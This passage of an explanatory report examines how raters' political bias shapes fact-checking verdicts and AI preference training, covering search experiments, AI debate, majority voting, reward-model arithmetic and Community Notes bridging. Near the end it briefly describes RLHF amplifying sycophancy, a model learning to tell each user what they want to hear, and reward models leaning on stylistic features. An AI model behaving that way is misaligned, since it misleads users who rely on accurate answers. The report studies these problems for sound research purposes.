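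A lower threshold for all articles isn't partisan bias. The effect of low-quality search results did not differ significantly between people whose politics matched the article and other people. Those whose politics matched were slightly more likely to get unreliable results, but chance could explain that (P = 0.083). The experiments show that searching can make verdicts less accurate, but they provide little evidence that it makes them more or less partisan.

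### Why the two studies differ

Part of the contradiction arises because the researchers measured different things. Suppose searching made every rater one point more trusting of every article. More people would believe the false articles, as Aslett and colleagues found, but the correlations that Resnick and colleagues calculated would stay the same. Searching could therefore have made raters too trusting while bringing liberals and conservatives closer together.

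The choice of articles matters too. Research barely changed political agreement on Godel's set of articles, which came from a team that included Aslett and chose popular stories in much the same way as the five experiments. The results also differed less where the articles were most similar.

The effect of searching probably depends less on the age of the articles than on whether reliable sources have addressed the specific claim in words that a rater is likely to type. Resnick's raters saw articles weeks or months after publication, when fact-checks might have appeared. But Aslett and colleagues used articles that were at least three months old in their third experiment, and searching still increased belief in false ones by 6.6 points.

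Searching doesn't always help people reject false claims, even on a widely covered subject. *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube* reports that 104 people found misleading videos about the pandemic less credible after searching, with the average rating of the videos' content falling from 2.2 to 1.9. But in Aslett's fourth experiment, which was also about COVID-19, searching made people believe more false articles. A search for an obscure claim about a well-known subject can still lead to a data void, where there is little reliable information to find.

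A search about handgun restrictions should usually turn up serious research, so Resnick's results are probably the better guide for answers on that topic. Searching is riskier when an AI system has invented a study or repeated an unusual phrase from an unreliable site, because a rater who pastes the sentence into a search engine may find the page the error came from and take it as confirmation.

It is unclear whether teaching raters to search better would prevent this. Elsweiler, Donabauer and colleagues (*Query Smarter, Trust Better?*, 2025) reanalysed the searches from Aslett's fifth experiment and found that people who correctly identified false articles made slightly more searches and used fewer words from the headline. But these habits may not be why they judged correctly, because someone who already doubts a story has more reason to keep searching and to use different words.

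Elsweiler and colleagues then gave 200 people a false article to check, and showed most of them one of four tips next to their search results. None of the tips significantly improved the quality of the sources people found. Of the people advised to read all the results before writing a query, 78% identified the article as false, compared with 60% of those who saw no tip. That is promising, but each group had only about 40 people, and the other three tip groups did slightly worse than the group with no tip.

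### Supplying the same evidence to everyone

Giving all raters the same links avoids poor searches, but one misleading link can then mislead every rater. When raters search separately, more of their mistakes cancel out. This probably explains why, in Resnick's study, raters who reviewed the same links agreed more with each other than raters who searched separately, but large groups of them matched the journalists less well.

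Whether raters should search for evidence themselves or share the same links depends on how many people judge each answer. With one rater per article, the two methods worked about equally well: ratings correlated with a journalist's at 0.521 for searching and 0.524 for shared links. With five or more raters, separate searches worked better. An employer who pays for a single verdict could reasonably supply the evidence to save the rater time, but one who averages many verdicts should have most of the raters search for themselves.

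The links also need to be chosen with care, because an employer who picked them alone might favour one side without noticing. Resnick and colleagues had liberals, moderates and conservatives each contribute a favourite link, and the groups often chose the same page.

### Doing the arithmetic for raters

Some evidence is hard to use even when it is on the screen, as with the handgun table. If people's politics affects how carefully they check the arithmetic, giving them the percentages should reduce the bias, because they would have less arithmetic to do.

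Gustafsson and colleagues tested this in two experiments with about 1,000 British residents each. Half saw a table of invented data on whether support for Islamic extremism had risen or fallen in German towns that relaxed their rules on Muslim prayer rooms. The rest saw the usual skin cream problem. Everyone tried their problem, then saw it again with help. In the first experiment, a text below the table worked through the arithmetic. In the second, the researchers put the percentages inside the table.

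They measured ideology with a scale of right-wing authoritarianism, which covers attitudes to authority, tradition and punishment, and compared people with especially high and especially low scores. The next table shows the bias on the prayer-room problem, meaning the gap in accuracy between congenial and uncongenial results. (The figures for the second attempt with the worked text follow from the published averages over both attempts.)

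| Help and participants | First attempt | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Worked text, low authoritarianism | 18 points | 14 points |
| Worked text, high authoritarianism | 23 points | 9 points |
| Percentages in table, low authoritarianism | 19 points | 13 points |
| Percentages in table, high authoritarianism | 33 points | 2 points |

The researchers conclude that the worked text reduced the bias only slightly, while adding percentages to the table reduced it substantially. The largest change was among people high in authoritarianism who saw a result that conflicted with their views. At first, 31% of them read it correctly, but 62% did once the table included percentages.

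The experiments were too small to show that one kind of help was much better than the other. On average, the worked text reduced the bias from about 21 points to 11, and the percentages reduced it from 26 to 8. The first change was not statistically significant, but each figure in the table compares two groups of only about 40 people. No group tried the problem twice without help, so some of the improvement could also have come from practice.

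Effort could still plausibly explain any difference, because the worked text also contained the correct percentages. People had to read a paragraph to find them and might have skipped it, whereas percentages in the table are hard to miss.

Other ways of simplifying data have had mixed results. Yu and Opfer showed some people the handgun or skin cream data as two lines of equal length instead of a table, with each line coloured to show what share of the cases had increased or decreased. Accuracy was 56% with the lines and 43% with the table. But the lines helped no more on the political problem than on the skin cream one, and didn't reduce the tendency of numerate people to do better when the data supported their prior opinion.

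Gustafsson and colleagues also describe two earlier attempts. Baker's team used numbers with a more obvious difference between the groups, which made people more accurate but left most of the bias. Dieckmann and colleagues gave people a forecast that a gun law would prevent between 500 and 9,000 sexual assaults, and asked which numbers in that range were most likely. People tended to choose the end that suited their views on guns. The bias was much smaller when a graph showed that the middle of the range was most likely.

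The help that worked best in these studies left people the least to interpret. People could read the answer almost directly from Dieckmann's graph. With the coloured lines, 44% of people still got the wrong answer, so their opinions could still have had a large effect.

An employer could apply this by showing raters the comparison that matters, such as "crime rose in 75% of cities with a ban and 84% of cities without one". Someone would have to choose that comparison, and a poor choice would mislead raters on both sides. The comparison would also not help raters much with the claim that the restrictions caused crime to fall, because no single pair of percentages settles that.

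### Hearing from two opposed advisers

An AI answer usually presents only one view of the evidence. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues tested whether adding an AI opponent that argues the other side helps raters. They asked 34 people with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 who were sceptical of the scientific consensus to judge claims that experts had checked against journal articles. One claim was that homemade cloth masks are less effective than surgical masks at blocking airborne bacteria and viruses.

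The judges gave a first verdict, discussed the claim with AI advisers over three rounds, then gave a final verdict. In some sessions, one adviser argued that the claim was true and another that it was false. In the others, a single adviser argued for a position chosen at random, so it was right about half the time. All the advisers used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts before and after the discussion.

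| Judges | Two opposed advisers | One adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

A debate between two opposed advisers made both groups about seven points more accurate. The gap between the groups was already small before the debate, and it stayed at about two points afterward.

With one adviser, the mainstream judges went from four points ahead of the sceptics to eight points behind. From Rahman and colleagues' figures, people seem to have been too easily persuaded, although the researchers suggest that people often resist an adviser who disagrees with them. When the adviser disagreed with a judge's first verdict, 75% of judges who had been wrong changed their verdict, as did 51% of those who had been right. Because most first verdicts were right, an adviser who disagreed was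 usually wrong.

A real AI system would be right more than half the time. If judges responded to it in the same way, a single adviser would need to be right about 70% of the time to match the accuracy that people reached with two. An adviser that was right 90% of the time would raise judges' accuracy to about 79%. But when that adviser was wrong, only about 38% of judges would reach the correct verdict, and finding such errors is the main reason to employ raters. The study doesn't report how often opposed advisers helped people overcome an equally persuasive mistake, but an objection at least gives a rater something to check.

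Debate also made people's confidence more realistic. The Brier score, which is 0 for someone who is always certain and always right, was 0.231 with two advisers and 0.335 with one.

The experiment provides less evidence about political bias. Rahman and colleagues grouped the judges by their beliefs about COVID-19, not by party, and reported each group's overall accuracy. They didn't separate claims that suited a judge's beliefs from claims that didn't, so two groups with similar scores could still be biased in opposite directions.

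The method is also slow, with each session taking about 11 minutes. Newer models may argue better than GPT-4o did, but they would do so for the false side too, so it isn't clear whether debate would now help more or less.

### Giving raters less reason to take sides

Searching and shared links add knowledge, while ready-made percentages save effort. Opposed advisers do both, since raters learn the objections to each position without having to look for them. None of these changes makes a rater care less about which answer is right, but they can still limit the effect of a motive, because clear evidence leaves raters fewer ways to justify the conclusion they want. A determined partisan could still accept every figure and dismiss the study as worthless.

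Hiding political names might weaken raters' motive to protect their identity. Draws and colleagues recommended this but didn't test whether it worked. It can also remove useful information, because a source can be a good reason to trust or doubt a claim. An employer could remove the governor's party from an answer about handgun restrictions, since the party has no bearing on whether the restrictions worked, and leave the citations, which raters need to check the answer.

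Another option is to ask a question that raters can answer without taking a side. *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations* (2023) describes an experiment by Hube, Fetahu and Gadiraju in which crowd workers labelled statements on controversial topics as neutral or opinionated. According to *Proceedings of the CSCW 2021 Workshop* (2021), workers with strong opinions produced biased labels. Labels became more consistent when workers had to predict how most other workers would label the statement.

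Asking raters to predict the majority's verdict resembles the evolution question, which religious Americans could answer correctly once it asked only what the theory says. But the labels can be consistent and still be wrong. If most of the workforce is on the left, all the raters will give left-leaning labels, including the conservatives. An employer could instead ask raters what most criminologists would conclude from the research, which is at least a better standard. That version would need its own test, because judging whether a sentence is opinionated is different from judging whether it is true.

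Hube and colleagues also tried reminding workers that their opinions could influence their labels. Reminders are easy to add, but they depend on people believing that the warning applies to them. Elsweiler and colleagues suspect that their search tips failed partly because overconfident people ignored them, and a warning about bias could fail for the same reason.

Employers often ask raters to explain their verdicts in writing. Raters who expect to do this may think more carefully, as in the experiments that Kunda reviewed, but a partisan rater might just write a better argument for the verdict they wanted. In Resnick's study, searchers had to submit a link to their best evidence, which is a modest form of justification, but the results can't separate the effect of submitting evidence from the effect of searching for it. Draws, Rieger and colleagues warn in *A Checklist to Combat Cognitive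 Biases in Crowdsourcing* that biases usually go unnoticed unless employers check for them, so it would be unwise to assume that written reasons work.

Splitting answers into single claims is also untested as a remedy for political bias. Facebook once had crowd workers identify an article's main factual claim and judge only that, while Resnick's raters judged how misleading the whole article was. Nobody appears to have compared the two methods for bias. If the handgun answer were split, raters of all politics could probably agree from official figures that violent crime fell. They would then disagree only about whether the restrictions caused part of the fall.

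But an answer can mislead even if every claim in it is true. It might say that crime fell after the restrictions and leave out that it fell just as much in neighbouring states. To catch this, raters would still have to judge the answer as a whole, and their politics could again influence the verdict when they decide which omissions matter.

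## From biased ratings to a trained model

Developers often collect several verdicts on the same answer. They may keep only the majority verdict, or train a reward model on all the verdicts. Both methods reduce the effect of random mistakes, but neither reliably removes a bias that many raters share.

### Majority votes in an unbalanced pool

Suppose every rater gives the correct verdict 90% of the time when it is congenial and 50% of the time when it is uncongenial, like rater A in the earlier 40-claim example. The pool is 80% left-wing and 20% right-wing. For each answer, the developer draws three raters at random and takes the majority verdict. (All these numbers are illustrative.)

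The chance that a randomly drawn rater is correct depends on which side the correct verdict suits:

If it suits the left: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82

If it suits the right: 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.58

The majority is wrong when at least two of the three raters are wrong. If *p* is the chance that one rater is correct, this happens with probability:

3*p*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *p*)³

The majority is therefore wrong on about 9% of items whose correct verdict suits the left and 38% of those whose correct verdict suits the right. With equal numbers of each, the overall error rate is 23%.

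In a pool with equal numbers from each side, a random rater is correct 70% of the time on both kinds of item, and the majority of a three-person panel is wrong about 22% of the time. Balancing the pool makes the two error rates equal but hardly changes the total. A quarter of panels drawn at random would still come entirely from one side.

### How choices become rewards

Preference training often uses choices between two answers instead of true-or-false verdicts. Liu and colleagues describe the standard way of learning from such choices, the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each answer a hidden score, called its reward, and assumes that the chance of a rater choosing answer 1 over answer 2 depends only on the difference between their rewards:

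P(choose 1) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

Rearranging this shows that the reward gap is the log-odds of choosing answer 1:

r₁ − r₂ = ln [P(choose 1) / P(choose 2)]

The gap is 0 if raters split evenly and about 1 if 73% of them choose answer 1.

The figures for the unbalanced pool also work as pairwise choices. Suppose each pair has a true answer that suits one side and a false answer that suits the other, and raters choose the true answer as often as they gave the correct verdict before. The gaps in favour of the true answer are:

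If the truth suits the left: ln (0.82 / 0.18) = 1.52

If the truth suits the right: ln (0.58 / 0.42) = 0.32

The reward model still prefers the true answer in both cases, but only weakly when it suits the right. The gap reaches zero when half of all choices go to the false answer. If the right-wing raters stay at 90%, that happens when the left-wing raters choose uncongenial true answers only 40% of the time:

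0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.5

When accuracy on uncongenial answers falls below 40%, the gap turns negative and the reward model scores the false answer higher. At 30%, for example, the gap is −0.32. In a balanced pool, accuracy on those answers would have to fall below 10% for this to happen, so balance protects much better against this reversal than against ordinary mistakes.

Real raters may come close to the flipping point. In the fourth experiment by Gawronski, Ng and Luke, participants accepted on average 70% of the true, strongly partisan headlines that favored their side and 38% of those that went against it. At those rates, if 80% of a rater pool were on one side, only 44% of the pool would accept a true headline that went against that side.

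### What more raters can and cannot fix

The next table shows how often the majority is wrong in panels of different sizes. The last row lowers accuracy on uncongenial items to 30%.

| Pool and item | 3 raters | 9 raters | 25 raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% left, correct verdict suits the left | 9% | 1% | under 0.1% |
| Balanced, either kind of item | 22% | 10% | 2% |
| 80% left, correct verdict suits the right | 38% | 31% | 21% |
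| The same, with 30% accuracy on uncongenial items | 62% | 69% | 79% |

Adding raters makes the majority verdict more likely to match what most of the pool would say, which helps if most of the pool would be right and does harm if most would be wrong. Even in the third row, a reward model trained on individual choices doesn't benefit in the same way. More choices would make the estimate of the 0.32 gap more precise but wouldn't make the gap larger.

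The table also assumes that raters on the same side make their mistakes independently, which is too optimistic. If a popular news channel has repeated a false figure about gun deaths, most of the raters who watch it may make the same mistake on the same answer.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, use a standard formula to show how much such overlap matters. Suppose 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and the correlation between raters' judgments within a group is 0.1. The number of raters is then equivalent to:

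1,000 / (1 + 199 × 0.1) ≈ 48 independent raters

Correlation alone makes the average less precise, whereas a systematic shift pushes it in one direction. If a fifth of all choices come from raters who are 15 percentage points more likely than they should be to choose one kind of answer, the overall share moves by 3 points, however many raters there are. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose these values for illustration because nobody has directly measured the correlation among people who rate AI answers. They write about distressed raters, but the arithmetic is the same for political bias.

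### How training can enlarge a small bias

After training the reward model, the developer adjusts the language model to produce answers with higher rewards. A penalty of strength λ discourages the language model from moving too far from its starting point. In the ideal case, this training multiplies the odds of giving one answer instead of another by e^(gap/λ), where gap is the first answer's reward minus the second's.

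With λ set to 0.1, a gap of 0.32 in favour of the true answer multiplies its odds by about 25. A model that began with an even chance of giving either answer would then give the true one 96% of the time, or 4% of the time if the gap were −0.32. The drop in left-wing raters' accuracy from 50% to 30% could therefore reverse the model's answer, although it moved the pool's choices by only 16 points. These figures assume ideal training and a reward model that fits each pair of answers separately, and neither assumption holds in practice.

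Because a reward model has to score answers that no rater has seen, it learns general features that go with being chosen. It would produce the gaps of 1.52 and 0.32 if it added 0.92 to an answer's score for being true and 0.60 for suiting the left. On a new question where it can't recognise the true answer, only the 0.60 would remain, and it would favour the left-wing answer whether or not that was correct. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), a study of stylistic features in answers, suggests that this risk is realistic, since it reports that reward models often rely on such features more heavily than human preferences do.

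In *BA-DPO*, Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) demonstrated this enlargement by introducing a bias themselves. They added a signature with a first name to the end of each answer, then simulated 60 raters who tended to favour answers signed with women's names. They trained a small language model on the simulated choices using standard direct preference optimization, which does not use a separate reward model. The model signed with a woman's name 50% of the time before training and 96% of the time afterwards. A political slant might not grow as much, because it is harder to detect than a name.

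### When most of the falsehoods favour one side

In the examples so far, the correct verdict favors each side equally often. The political news that people share may be much less balanced. Kelly Garrett and Robert Bond asked 1,204 Americans to judge statements based on widely shared stories from the first half of 2019. Every two weeks, they chose ten true stories and ten false ones, and a separate group judged which side each statement would help.

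According to Ohio State University's *Conservatives more susceptible to believing falsehoods* (2021), 65% of the true statements favoured liberals and 10% favoured conservatives. Of the false statements, 46% favoured conservatives and 23% favoured liberals. The rest were neutral.

Among 100 true and 100 false statements with these proportions, the correct verdict would suit the left on 111 (65 + 46) and the right on 33 (10 + 23). The table applies the error rates of the illustrative three-rater panels to those 144 statements.

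| Pool | Mistakes that favour the left | Mistakes that favour the right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 7 | 24 | 31 |
| 80% left | 13 | 9 | 22 |
| 80% right | 3 | 42 | 45 |

The correct verdict suits the left on 77% of the statements, and a mistake on any of these favours the right. More than three quarters of the balanced pool's mistakes therefore favour the right, even though its error rate is the same for both kinds of statement. A model trained on its labels would be too generous to right-wing claims. The left-wing pool makes fewer mistakes because its bias happens to fit this set of statements. Even someone who knew nothing would be correct 77% of the time by always giving the verdict that suited the left.

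That isn't a good reason to hire mostly left-wing raters. The same pool would do worse than a balanced one if most of the falsehoods in a set favoured the left, and the developer may not know in advance which side they favour. Garrett and Bond chose stories by how much attention each received on social media in one half-year, and an AI system's answers could contain a very different mix of falsehoods.

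Their participants also differed from the identical raters in the example. Both sides tended to believe claims that favoured them, but liberals were better at telling true statements from false ones overall, and conservatives were more inclined to call any statement true. Balancing such a pool by party would change its average skill as well as its bias.

### Political lean in reward models

Fulay, Brannon and colleagues gave an early warning in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024) that training for truth and training for political neutrality might conflict. They trained reward models to prefer true statements to false ones, using four datasets that covered science questions, facts from Wikipedia, common misconceptions and obvious everyday facts. They then had the models score 13,855 pairs of political statements, each with a left-wing and a right-wing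 statement on the same topic.

Across three model sizes and four datasets, the models gave the left-wing statements higher average rewards in 11 of 12 cases. The lean usually grew with model size. It also varied by topic, with the models favouring left-wing statements on labour unions and right-wing ones on taxation and the death penalty.

Biased verdicts on contested topics are an unlikely cause of the lean, because at most about 2% of any dataset was political, and Fulay and colleagues removed the political content they found before training. They also tested whether false statements and right-wing statements happened to share some wording, such as more uses of "not", but this seemed to explain the lean in only one dataset. They left the cause open. The models may have already learned from ordinary text to associate certain political positions with factual writing.

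Fulay and colleagues also found a left-wing lean in three existing reward models that developers had trained on general preference data. A similar lean appeared after training on science questions, so a lean in the finished model is poor evidence that the raters were biased. Many of the political statements expressed values, so preferring one to another wasn't necessarily a factual error. The largest models the researchers trained had 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), so their results are weak evidence of the size of any lean in today's leading systems.

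### Changing the raters and retraining the model

A later study, *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), tested the influence of raters more directly by training separate copies of the same models on ratings from different groups. The ratings came from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, who all rated answers to prompts about gender on qualities such as toxicity and emotional awareness.

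Models trained on liberals' ratings scored about 5 percentage points higher on emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives' ratings (p = 0.010). The researchers used equal numbers of ratings from each group and found a consistent difference across seven models, so the raters' politics, or something correlated with them, influenced the result. However, training on the two groups' ratings of emotional awareness made no detectable difference to toxicity.

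This is good evidence that a difference between political groups can survive training, but the raters were judging emotional awareness rather than accuracy. Emotional awareness has no reference verdict, so neither group was wrong. Another AI model scored the trained models' answers, though it agreed with human experts 85% of the time. A similar experiment on factual answers would need to train one model on left-wing raters' verdicts and another on right-wing raters', then compare both models' answers with reference verdicts on claims that suit each side.

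### Inconsistent raters and audits

Some ratings may not express any settled judgment. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for people who had rated the same or very similar material more than once. One person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Another gave 100 for harmfulness to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and 0 to a similar request worded differently.

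Such inconsistency can look like random carelessness and still shift a pooled label in one direction. If it were random, removing the least consistent raters would leave the average about the same. But the less consistent half rated material as 13 points less harmful, on average, than the more consistent half, and removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful in 18.6% of cases.

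Ideology explained little or none of the differences in consistency between raters. A developer who screened for consistency would probably not change the pool's political balance much, and wouldn't necessarily remove its partisan bias, since Rater A could give the same verdicts every time. The raters were also judging harm, and those judgments depend more on values than a verdict about a crime figure does.

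Agreement between raters can't rule out a shared bias. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose looking instead for changes in raters' choices over time and between topics, using timestamps and, where available, rater identities. Their framework is an audit plan and has no data from raters so far. To adapt it to politics, a developer would need to record raters' political outlooks. The developer could then check whether raters with opposing outlooks disagree more on contested topics during an election while continuing to agree on other work.

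### Politically balanced panels

In *Investigating Vaccine Buyer's Remorse*, Stanley, Datta and colleagues (2026) used a balanced panel to measure how often YouTube comments expressed regret about COVID-19 vaccination. One Democrat, one Republican and one Independent labelled each of 2,000 comments, and the majority decided the label. The raters judged what a comment expressed, not whether its claims about vaccines were true.

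This design prevents panels made up entirely of one side, but it gives the Independent a lot of power. Suppose the two partisans have the illustrative accuracies of 90% and 50%, and the Independent is correct 70% of the time. The partisans disagree on half of the items, and the Independent decides those. The panel errs on 20% of items, slightly less than a panel of three raters drawn from a balanced pool would.

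The design works much worse when one side is right about something that the other firmly rejects. If 90% of left-wing raters and 10% of right-wing raters accept a true claim about the climate, the partisans will disagree 82% of the time. The verdict then depends almost entirely on the Independents, who may know no more about the subject. A panel made up only of left-wing and right-wing raters, in equal numbers, would do no better than a coin toss on average.

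Balancing the rater pool can also fail if raters write their own questions. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses a bias towards answers that agree with the user's stated view, and suggests that it may be strongest when the same person writes the question and judges the answers. Left-wing raters might ask left-wing questions and reward left-wing answers, and right-wing raters might do the same for their side. The model would then learn to tell each user what they want to hear, even though the pool was balanced. Having raters judge questions written by people on the other side should reduce this.

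Some disagreements have more than one acceptable answer. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Malaysia's independence, which people may date to 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed. In the study, 20 Malaysians could accept or reject each of three answers separately. At least two answers won majority support on 79% of 107 prompts, and picking a single winner would have discarded all but one of them. The prompts mostly concerned values and local customs, so the figure would probably be lower for factual questions. A developer should still check whether a question is ambiguous before treating a disagreement as bias.

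### Estimating each rater's bias

A developer could leave the pool unbalanced and correct for each rater's tendencies instead. With true-or-false verdicts, this means estimating each rater's partisan bias from their acceptance thresholds. With pairwise choices, it means adding a bias term to the Bradley-Terry model, as Ferrara and colleagues do:

Log-odds of choosing answer 1 = reward gap + the rater's bias towards answer 1

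The illustrative raters fit this model exactly. A left-wing rater chooses a true left-wing answer 90% of the time (log-odds of 2.20) and a true right-wing answer 50% of the time (log-odds of 0). A reward gap of 1.10 in favour of the truth and a bias of 1.10 towards the left produce both results. Right-wing raters have the same gap and the opposite bias. If the developer could correctly estimate and remove these biases, the reward gap would be 1.10 whichever side the truth suited, instead of 1.52 and 0.32.

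On the planted biases, the method removed between 81% and 95% of the shift that standard training had caused, and its estimates of individual raters' biases correlated at 0.95 or higher with the true ones. With real raters who favoured longer answers, it removed about half of the extra length. The developer must first say which feature might be causing bias and be able to detect it in every answer. For political bias, someone would have to label which side each answer suits.

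The harder problem is that, as Ferrara and colleagues prove, raters' choices show how their biases differ from each other but not how biased they are on average. Adding the same amount to every rater's bias towards left-wing answers, and subtracting it from the reward for those answers, leaves every predicted choice unchanged. In the example, the choices show that left-wing and right-wing raters are 2.20 apart, but not that the neutral point lies halfway between them. If the developer assumed that the average rater in the 80% left-wing pool was neutral, the gaps would still be very uneven, at 1.76 when the truth suited the left and 0.44 when it suited the right.

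This makes the method unreliable when one side is right. Suppose nearly all raters prefer answers saying that human activity is warming the climate. They could be biased towards the left or simply correct, and their choices would look the same. Ferrara and colleagues let the developer set a target, such as having the feature appear in half of the model's answers. A target of half is reasonable for men's and women's names in a signature, but for the cause of global warming it would train the model to give the wrong answer half of the time.

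### Agreement across political sides

X's Community Notes, in which users rate each other's notes on posts, uses a different rule, known as bridging, which rewards agreement between people who usually disagree. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, describe the model at the centre of the system:

Predicted rating = overall average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

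The system learns all these values from the ratings alone, and raters who rate notes similarly get similar viewpoint scores. If a note's support comes only from raters on one side, the viewpoint term accounts for most of that support, and the note's helpfulness score stays low. X publishes a note only if its helpfulness score is high enough and it passes further checks.

The table shows how this would correct the unbalanced pool in the worked example. It leaves out leniency and assumes the two sides' viewpoints are equally far from zero.

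| Note | Share of pool rating it helpful | Score after allowing for viewpoint |
|---|---|---|
| True, suits the left | 82% | 0.70 |
| True, suits the right | 58% | 0.70 |
| False, suits the left | 42% | 0.30 |
| False, suits the right | 18% | 0.30 |

The large left-wing majority no longer matters, and true notes score well above false ones. But the correction works only if both sides have some ability to recognise the truth. If 90% of the left and 10% of the right accept a true note, its score is 0.50. A false note that 90% of the right and 10% of the left accept also scores 0.50, so X would have to publish both notes or neither.

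In practice, it leaves most notes unpublished. Andreou and Sirivianos analysed more than 200 million ratings and found that only 10.85% of notes were published. *Community Notes* (2025) cites a report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, which found that 74% of accurate notes correcting election misinformation had not won enough agreement. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) describes accurate but politically sensitive notes that remain unpublished for the same reason.

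Raters may also divide along lines other than left and right. When Andreou and Sirivianos allowed for a second kind of disagreement, they found one that seemed to reflect trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets. Among notes with at least 100 ratings and little political disagreement, X had published 71.5% of those with little of this second kind of disagreement, but 11.7% of those with the most. Some of the unpublished notes may have been less helpful. Still, a developer who balanced raters by party could miss a similar division over vaccines, where trust in health agencies may matter more than party.

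X used a simple majority rule until 28 February 2022. In *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026) studied 8,805 notes from the months before and after X dropped that rule. Raters became less clearly divided into two opposing camps, although they also gave each other's notes more negative ratings. X had told them about the new rule, so some may have changed how they rated. The researchers couldn't rule out other causes, such as the arrival of new users, but the division also weakened among people active in both periods.

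It is less clear that the notes improved. Ten independent evaluators judged 80 notes from each period. The later notes scored higher on average, 28.8 against 15.5, but the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.155). The new rule also reached a decision on fewer notes than a majority rule would have.

A social media platform can leave a disputed note unpublished, but an AI system still has to answer when a user asks about gun control. If the developer discards every item on which the sides disagree, the model will learn very little about contested topics from the ratings, and its answers will depend on the rest of its training. Ali and colleagues found that training reduced toxicity by only 0.039 when they kept just the ratings on which everyone agreed, compared with 0.242 when they kept all the ratings. Raters had disagreed on about 85% of the answers, so the smaller amount of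 data probably explains much of the difference.

The developer could instead keep the disputed items and reward answers that both sides accept. Like an instruction to be neutral, this approach may suit questions about values, but on factual questions it could reward vague answers such as "experts continue to debate the causes of climate change".

Ferrara and colleagues suggest using a small set of judgments from people known to be unbiased to determine the average level of bias, which the raters' choices alone can't show. For factual answers, the developer could use reference claims checked against official data, with equal numbers favouring each side. If left-wing raters choose the true answer 90% of the time when it favours their side and 50% when it doesn't, the developer can calculate their bias directly as 1.10 and apply the correction to other answers. This assumes the bias is the same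 on both sets, but in the German study by Stolp and colleagues, the strength of a person's bias was inconsistent between topics. The developer would therefore need separate reference claims for each topic, and these would be hardest to find for disputed questions about cause and effect.
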